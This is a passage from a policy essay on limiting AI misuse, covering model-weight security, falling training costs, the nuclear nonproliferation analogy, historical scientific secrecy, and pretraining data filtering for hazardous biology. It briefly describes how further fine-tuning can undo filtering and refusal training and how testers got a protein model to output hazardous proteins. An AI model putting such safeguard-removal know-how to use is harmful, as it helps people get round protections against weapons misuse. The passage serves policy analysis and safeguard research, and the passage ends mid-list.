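Even a company that had deleted every copy of a model's weights could not prove it to a rival state. Barnett explains that developers normally train a frontier model with many copies of the weights spread across different chips, and save many checkpoints, which are versions stored during training. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy is easy to hide. Tamper-proof records of training might not prove deletion either, because someone could extract the weights from the hardware without leaving a trace in the records, and the developer could do this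 more easily than an outsider. A thief might also have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

The chance of a loss grows over time. Imagine that ten organisations hold the weights and that each has a 2% chance per year of losing them, independently of the others. The chance that none of them loses the weights in a given year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Over 20 years it is 0.98 to the 200th power, or about 2%. With only three holders, the 20-year figure would still be only about 30%. With ten holders who each had a yearly risk of 0.2%, it would be about 67%. For a 90% chance of 20 years without a loss, each of the ten holders in this example could have a yearly risk of at most about one in 1,900. Nobody has measured the real risk, and it would differ between holders and over the years.

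Barnett thinks that if someone leaked the weights to a few people instead of posting them publicly, the authorities might be able to intervene before the weights spread further. The authorities would still find it extremely difficult to verify that none of those people had made another copy.

### Toner's objection

Even if no weights ever leaked or were stolen, falling costs would undermine the policy. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some groups will try, and that society cannot reliably stop them today. She reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as concluding that the only answer is to indefinitely keep the models from spreading, and she rejects that conclusion.

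Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which concern the best models of the day, from fixed-capability targets, which concern one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. A government might pursue a frontier target to learn how close AI is to human-level ability, and it can do this by watching the largest computing clusters. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because a model that can help make a pathogen stays just as dangerous when better models exist.

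She illustrates the effect of falling costs with an imaginary history of nuclear technology in which a bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment every few years. At first governments could track large stocks of uranium and the few plants able to enrich it. Later they would have to track smaller amounts held by more people. Eventually they would have to scrutinize anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective each year, since there would be more people and places to check than any agency could manage.

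Real nuclear weapons did not get easier to make in this way, but Toner says AI does. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often be done on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's result for gaming GPUs suggests the gap may be even shorter.

This also weakens one of the arguments for chip controls. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and model scores, and infer that a group without many chips cannot have capable AI. The correlation is a good guide to who can build the best model this year, but a poor guide to who will be able to build last year's best model five years from now.

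Toner limits her objection in two ways. She thinks export controls on chips may be useful for frontier targets, since they can reduce the number of countries and companies able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, even though they cannot stop someone from putting eight in a basement. She also does not apply her objection to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. People have long experience of adapting to new tools in the hands of criminals, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

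The hardest part of her objection to answer is about liberty. A regime that started with a few companies would have to extend to small firms, then to universities and private owners, to achieve the same result. It would end as universal oversight of computation, which weight control was meant to avoid. A supporter could reply that governments might slow the fall in costs by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, but they would be hard to verify and would limit what scientists may study.

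### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear policy is the main evidence that nonproliferation can last. In the 1960s the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts his fear that many others would follow as the cost fell "by a factor of two to five times". The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Of those eight states, only China, India and Israel have nuclear weapons today. But the fall in cost McNamara feared is smaller than the fall in training compute that Epoch AI estimates for a single year.

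In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. They call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot do without. For bombs that is plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

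AI also has many more ordinary uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, so strict controls on it have little effect on most industries, while controls on AI would affect almost all of them. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. US agreements with nearly 50 countries rely on this distinction. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are also fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, unlike a file.

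The third difference that Horowitz and Kahn describe between nuclear weapons and AI applies less here. They say that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This is a good reason to doubt that one model will decide the balance of power between states. For a terrorist, AI is closer to the nuclear case, because what matters is whether a model gives enough help to make a particular weapon. Horowitz and Kahn are unsure whether AI's help with such weapons is a real or hypothetical danger, so they have less reason to care about that threshold.

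Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the nuclear regime also took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though it had a physical material, uranium, to control. An AI regime could need all of this and still have to adapt every year as AI gets cheaper. The comparison therefore gives some hope that rival states can cooperate to keep weapons from terrorists when both want to, but little reason to expect AI controls to last as long as nuclear ones.

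### How long weight control can last

Restricting access to model weights may be worthwhile even if the restrictions are certain to fail eventually. Toner favours keeping the newest models private for months or years before equivalents become freely available, because defenders can use the time. She thinks many people who call for nonproliferation would be satisfied with a delay of a year or two, even though they talk as if nonproliferation should be permanent. Horowitz and Kahn see export controls as a way to gain time, leaving governments to decide how to use it.

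Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical. They think nonproliferation can gain at most a few months, because open models and paid access already put strong AI within reach of most people. They also warn that a country that relies on one barrier will suffer more when it breaks. That is a reason to prepare other defences, but it doesn't justify publishing dangerous weights sooner. Their estimate of a few months also applies to present policy, under which developers may publish what they like.

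Without monitoring of processors, how long control lasts depends mostly on whether developers publish their models. Open models now trail the frontier by three to nine months. If some developers keep publishing models that close to the frontier, a dangerous ability will probably become available to everyone within that time, however well the first developer guards its own weights. If all the leading developers stopped publishing models with that ability, and blocked imitation, control could last until others could afford to retrain such a model, which would take between two and six years for the group with $1 million. Chip controls and secrecy about training methods might extend this somewhat. Cheap copies from a thief or a less careful state could end control sooner.

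Good security makes a large difference over such short periods. If ten organisations hold the weights and each has a 2% yearly risk of losing them, the chance that none does so in four years is about 45%. At a 0.2% yearly risk, it is about 92%. To reach the lower risk, a government would have to supervise the ten organisations closely, which it can do without monitoring personal computers. Extending the delay from years to decades would mean preventing small groups from training their own models, and the authorities would have to know what small machines were doing to prevent that.

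## Classifying hazardous scientific knowledge

Once the weights of a capable model have spread, governments can still try to limit the hazardous knowledge available to it. A model learns mostly from published text, so a result that nobody publishes is unlikely to appear in its training data. Keeping results secret would restrict scientists and journals, but not ordinary computer owners.

Under classification, the law limits who may see certain information and punishes people who disclose it. Under voluntary withholding, researchers or editors choose not to publish. Publication review lies between the two, since a committee reads papers before publication and advises the authors to publish them, cut parts of them or hold them back.

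Hazardous scientific knowledge can be a fact about nature, such as whether a reaction can sustain itself. It can also be a design that combines known facts into something that works, or a practical skill that people learn by doing and often cannot write down. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a fact independently, and a good reader can sometimes work out a design from published facts, but skills spread mostly through the people who have them.

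### The physicists who censored themselves

Nuclear physicists tried withholding results voluntarily before any government asked them to. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), traces the idea to Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1935 that laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

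News that uranium nuclei can split reached New York in January 1939. A splitting nucleus would set off others only if it released enough neutrons, so the number of neutrons was the fact to keep secret. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work private, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, warning that extremely dangerous bombs might follow. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. He told Joliot he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission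 releases neutrons.

By then the Columbia group had found the same thing, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. Szilard and his friends won over the journal's editor, leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington, but the French refused. A mistaken press report had led them to believe that Americans had already announced their discovery. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had proposed, and they feared losing credit and research money to rivals. The US government's history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Weart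 says their results set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

War made a stricter system possible. In June 1940, as the German army overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee withheld sensitive papers, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates so that the authors would get credit. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, without government involvement.

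This was too late to hide the general idea, since the possibility of an enormously destructive bomb was already common knowledge in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986). But the details still mattered. In the spring of 1940 Fermi had withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong later that year and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

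### Knowledge that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, made nuclear secrecy automatic in the United States. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about making the material for them, until the government releases it. An official normally has to decide to classify a document, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out in a library.

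In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, to test how much of a design someone could work out without any secrets. A third physicist later replaced one of them. They could order calculations from the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that a supervisor's expression would not give anything away. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of countries might follow the first nuclear powers. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the experiment's declassified papers.

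The physicists chose the harder of two designs, partly because it interested them more, and finished in December 1966 after about three person-years. One recalled a Livermore designer telling them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the one at Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, reads the result as an official finding that weapon design had essentially no secrets left. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious because the government has blacked out so much of the report that outsiders cannot tell whether the design would have worked.

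The experiment tested only design. The designers did not have to make the plutonium, which the report treats as the main expense, at roughly $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them. They were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and their supervisor doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well. Unlike the wartime scientists, the designers also knew from the start that a bomb would work.

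In 1979 the government tried to enforce the Restricted Data rule against the press. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had pieced the explanation together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In March, in *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge blocked the article because it might help a medium-sized country to build a hydrogen bomb sooner. While the case continued, a researcher found similar information in reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter that contained much of the same material, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government may stop private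 citizens from publishing weapon ideas they have worked out themselves.

### The bird flu papers

Biology has relied more on publication review. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The US government's biosecurity advisory board reviewed their papers and in December recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

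Flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments in January 2012, and it lasted about a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, partly because health agencies could use the details to look for dangerous changes in natural viruses. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed itself, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

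The board could only advise. No working system existed for sharing the redacted details with scientists who had good reason to see them, so removing those details from the papers would have kept them from people working on defences as well as from attackers.

### Szilard's dilemma

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard could not explain why physicists should keep quiet without spreading the secret, and the later disputes raised the same problem. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* suggested to readers that Morland's article was substantially right. The dispute over the flu papers publicized the fact that the experiment had worked.

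Revealing that a dangerous design exists can help others find it, even if the details stay secret. Nielsen retells an interview in which Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. Nielsen thinks that knowing such a recipe exists can be almost enough for someone to find it, and admits that scientists feel a strong temptation to prove that it exists.

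In 1939, though, mistrust did more damage than explaining the danger. Joliot's team already understood what a chain reaction might mean, and Szilard's letter gave them little they could not have worked out themselves. They refused to withhold their results because they expected someone else to publish first.

### What AI can rediscover

Withholding a result keeps a model from memorizing it, but the model may not need to, because it can combine public facts or derive something new.

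Secrecy works best at stopping an AI from recalling hazardous knowledge, but old publications can undermine it even against recall. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found ten existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Still, the episode showed that a model can find forgotten papers that specialists have missed. A hazardous result in an obscure journal may therefore be much easier to find than it seems.

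Combining public information already defeated secrecy in the Nth Country Experiment, and apparently in Morland's case too. When the US Department of Energy released the Livermore report, it blacked out even the list of public sources that the physicists had used, apparently because knowing which public documents matter was itself sensitive. A model that can read and compare a large technical library could identify the relevant documents for someone who lacks the training. Classification can do little about this unless the government also withdraws documents that libraries and websites already hold.

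The evidence on deriving new results comes mainly from mathematics. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof came close to testing rediscovery directly. It gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions with AI models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The people who set the questions had already solved them but had not published the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before they were solved. After feedback from experts, OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

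On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took computing equivalent to around three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven.

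Some of the manuscripts were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported, and later corrected others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, because it is hard to judge the model's limits from its successes alone.

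Even so, the results are strong evidence that models can now derive answers that experts had not found. One laboratory's restraint would not prevent this, because Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). But an attacker needs one particular answer, and a model that solves one problem in eleven may fail to find it even after many attempts. The attacker must also know what to ask. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, so that protection may be weakening too.

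### Results that need a laboratory

Mathematics is unusually easy to rediscover because a mathematician or model reasons from stated assumptions and needs no materials. A computer can check a proof once it is translated into a language like Lean, so a model can try thousands of problems and discard the failures with little effort. But this check has limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study that found that the Lean proof behind one of OpenAI's best-known results did not correspond to the accompanying paper.

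A model cannot check a claim about a pathogen or an explosive so easily, because checking it requires a physical experiment. The Livermore physicists believed their fission bomb design was credible without a test, but wrote that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Experimental errors can also go unnoticed for a long time, as the error in the German measurement of carbon did.

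The secrets of 1940 include an example of each kind. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, reasoned from published physics that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could split as uranium does. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. A capable model given only the physics that was public then might well make the same prediction. In June, two physicists at Berkeley reported the first step of the process without noticing its connection to fission, and a model that read their paper might have found it. Fermi, however, had to measure his carbon figure, which took pure material and careful work.

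Computer security is closer to mathematics. Willison (2026) reported on 1 August that Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to discover cryptographic weaknesses, and that running the model cost $100,000. Such a discovery needs no laboratory and can be harmful as soon as someone makes it. Secrecy about methods of breaking codes or software is therefore likely to fail sooner than secrecy about experimental biology.

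A model may also shorten experimental work by choosing which experiments to run, so the need for experiments delays an attacker but may not stop one. The length of the delay depends on who has the equipment. The French and Columbia groups found that fission releases neutrons within weeks of each other, although they were the only two groups then doing that kind of experiment.

### Skill that nobody writes down

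Some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon may never have been written down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and pass on in person. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of that knowledge would die with them. Later builders would still have the textbooks but would have to reinvent much of the craft, and in that sense people could "uninvent" the bomb.

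The supervisor of the Nth Country Experiment held a similar view. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. His own experiment weakens this argument, because three able beginners produced a design without any mentor from the weapons programme. They did not have to build it, though, and most of the tacit knowledge may lie in the craft of building.

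The best direct evidence on whether AI can replace such skill comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

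Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used a harmless virus to work on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and no instruction except safety training. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

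Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These findings fit the argument from tacit knowledge, since a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. However, novices without AI did much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected, which counts against the argument because people usually learn this skill from a mentor.

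The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few participants did that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training with them. The study also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make real work harder, and automated equipment, which could make it easier. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

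Members of the internet group could read whatever biologists had published online, and 71 of the 76 still failed to complete the core tasks, so publishing a method does not immediately put it within a beginner's reach. But if a thousand beginners had the same laboratory and did equally well, about 66 would succeed. That would be far too many if a real weapon were as easy to make and a single success could kill millions.

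### What secrecy costs

Classification slows research unrelated to weapons, because the same results are often useful for weapons and for other work. Fermi objected to Szilard's plan because he considered publication basic to scientific morality. Szilard himself recognized that young physicists could not make a name for themselves without publishing, and suggested paying them extra. Scientists today would share Joliot's fears about credit and funding, and a company or country that obeyed the rules would lose ground to one that did not.

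Secret work also gets less criticism. Outside experts found the error behind OpenAI's three withdrawals within a day because they could read the manuscripts. But other mathematicians cannot test the company's 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a part of modern physics, because OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be sure the proof is correct, and does not cite danger as a reason.

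The loss to defenders may be larger. Vaccine makers and agencies that watch for outbreaks need to know which changes make a virus dangerous, and software companies cannot repair a flaw that nobody tells them about. A government can reduce this loss by giving secret results to approved researchers, as Breit's committee did when it circulated withheld papers to a limited number of physicists. That was easier in 1940, when only a small group in a few laboratories needed the papers. Thousands of researchers and officials in almost every country might help defend against a pandemic, and any of them could leak the results.

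### Policing questions

If models can derive a secret, protecting it means controlling what people ask the models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous questions, but it must first know which ones are dangerous. A detailed list of forbidden results would itself be a hazard if every AI company held a copy, while a vague list would block much ordinary science.

Neither list would bind someone running an open-weight model at home. Under the Restricted Data rule, a nuclear weapon design that such a model worked out from public documents could be a state secret as soon as the model produced it, but the authorities would have no way to know it existed. To enforce the rule, they would have to monitor private computers, so applying secrecy to AI's own discoveries leads to monitoring all computation.

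Without monitoring of all computation, a secret that a frontier model can derive may last only until open-weight models catch up, which currently takes three to nine months. Developers could lengthen that time by not publishing the weights, or by removing hazardous material from training data so that models have less to reason from. Results that need rare equipment or long practice could stay secret for years, especially if attackers also have trouble getting the materials. But one laboratory that publishes can end the secrecy for everyone, as Joliot's did. For dangerous experiments, the surest protection is to decide beforehand whether anyone should do them, because an experiment that is never done produces no results to leak. The flu researchers paused their work only after two teams had made the viruses.

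## Removing hazardous data from AI training

Secrecy works only for unpublished results. A lot of hazardous science is already in journals, textbooks and websites, and a language model trained on much of the internet learns some of it. Developers can prevent part of this by removing hazardous documents from the training data.

### How filtering works

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, a long first stage in which the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Developers can filter this collection by running a program that looks for hazardous documents, deleting the ones it flags, and pretraining the model on the rest. A simple filter searches for words on a list, while a more careful one uses a classifier, a small AI model trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous documents from harmless ones.

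Most other safeguards are added after pretraining. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a user can recover it, while a model pretrained on filtered data has much less to recover. Filtering still has an effect after the developer has lost control of the model, because downloaded copies lack the knowledge too. As with every safeguard on a released model, a determined user can undo filtering, in this case by training the model further. Researchers have mainly tried to measure how much harder filtering is to undo than refusal training.

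### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one version on unfiltered data and removed text related to biological weapons from the data for the others, using facts from a public benchmark as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

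The filter flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a list and let the rest through. Over 90% of the collection passed. The strictest version deleted every flagged document. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did.

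The benchmark is multiple-choice, and the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking, a method applied after training, lowered scores slightly more. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

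Filtering did much better than circuit breaking when the researchers trained the models further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

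O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much further training, and that anyone able to do that much could probably do more. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power. The makers of the benchmark spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack they tried. They note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it too, so the model may add little. But a much stronger model could add more by explaining a paper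 to a beginner or combining it with other papers.

The experiment is good evidence that filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model more thoroughly than a safeguard added after training. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the researchers trained theirs only until the unfiltered version scored 50% on the benchmark, and the models were less capable than others of their size. The benchmark also tests facts, not whether anyone could make a weapon with the model's help.

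### Later experiments

Two later studies used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain a hazardous passage. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though frontier models are far bigger than any in the study.

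Rathi and Radford tested whether a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than the one trained on unfiltered data.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the deleted documents as negative examples, adjusting the weights at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting them. Their largest model, with about one billion weights, needed 20 times as much further medical training as a model that had only been through filtering to match an unfiltered model. Their smallest needed three times as much. The method somewhat worsened performance in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. Even for the largest model, the further training was a tiny fraction of the original pretraining.

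The results are less encouraging for protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and the gap grew with model size. However, a modest amount of further training on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself.

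They also found that a model needed data on a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting that family. Removing only some families hardly changed performance on the others. Since data on other families does not easily make up for the missing data, there is reason to control access to the data itself.

### How companies use it

Anthropic tested filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that this reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved useful abilities. On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, a model that scored 40% would drop to 35%, still well above guessing.

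According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier laboratories do at least basic filtering. Several companies have publicly mentioned their filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company's filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or only removes a few obvious documents.

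Filtering matters most for open-weight models, yet O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he had not seen much about data filtering from open-source developers. Developers of biological models have been more willing to use it. Maiwald and colleagues call it the safeguard of choice for these models and cite Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, whose developers left out large amounts of viral data. Biological models particularly need filtering because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains, they cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. The same review reports that testers still got ESM3 to reproduce some known hazardous proteins.

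Developers also have to decide how much to remove. A broad filter deletes a lot of ordinary medicine and biology, while a narrow one may miss something dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for AI safeguards, sorts biological content by risk. Under its scheme, only a very small set of the most dangerous topics should be absent from training data, and models with controlled access could keep a wider set of sensitive topics for legitimate scientists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could instead filter its model and let it consult a database of the missing knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. The model's ability to use information in the prompt, which is a weakness after release, would be useful here.

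### Graded access to biological data

A filter controls what one developer uses to train one model, but the hazardous data stays available to everyone else. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling new data before AI developers can get it. Doni Bloomfield is a law professor at Fordham University, and his co-authors include the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University. A shorter version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

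The proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
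| 2 | How viruses able to cause animal pandemics behave, including how they cross between species | Only users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, on secure computers |
| 4 | How altered viruses could be worse than natural ones | Screening beforehand, on secure computers with the strictest checks |

At the two highest levels, the data would stay in a trusted research environment. Researchers would send their programs to secure computers that hold the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained there would also have to stay inside. Health researchers in England already use a similar system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records without taking copies, though not to train large AI models.

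Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. Regulators would lift restrictions on a pathogen causing a serious outbreak so that health agencies could share data quickly.

Laboratory data can be a bottleneck in a way that text cannot, because a model can combine public documents, but somebody has to measure how a change to a virus affects its behaviour. More computing power does not replace those measurements if Bloomfield and colleagues are right that cells and whole organisms are too complex and noisy for a model to predict the effect from the genetic sequence alone. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National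 Academies, says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

The assumption may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well from such limited data. Large collections of sequences are already public, and the proposal covers only future data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

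### How the gap can fill again

Any filter lets some hazardous knowledge through. If a collection held 100,000 hazardous documents and a filter caught 99% of them, 1,000 would remain. Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They found that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer sets it to delete more, though this also removes more harmless text.

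A model may also infer what the filter removed, as the earlier results in mathematics suggest. The results for viral families in Maiwald's experiment suggest that this is harder when the answer depends on measured data, but the models in that experiment only predict protein sequences, and a strong general model might do better.

Other abilities come from what people add to a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains", meaning improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. They work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and they describe three main kinds:

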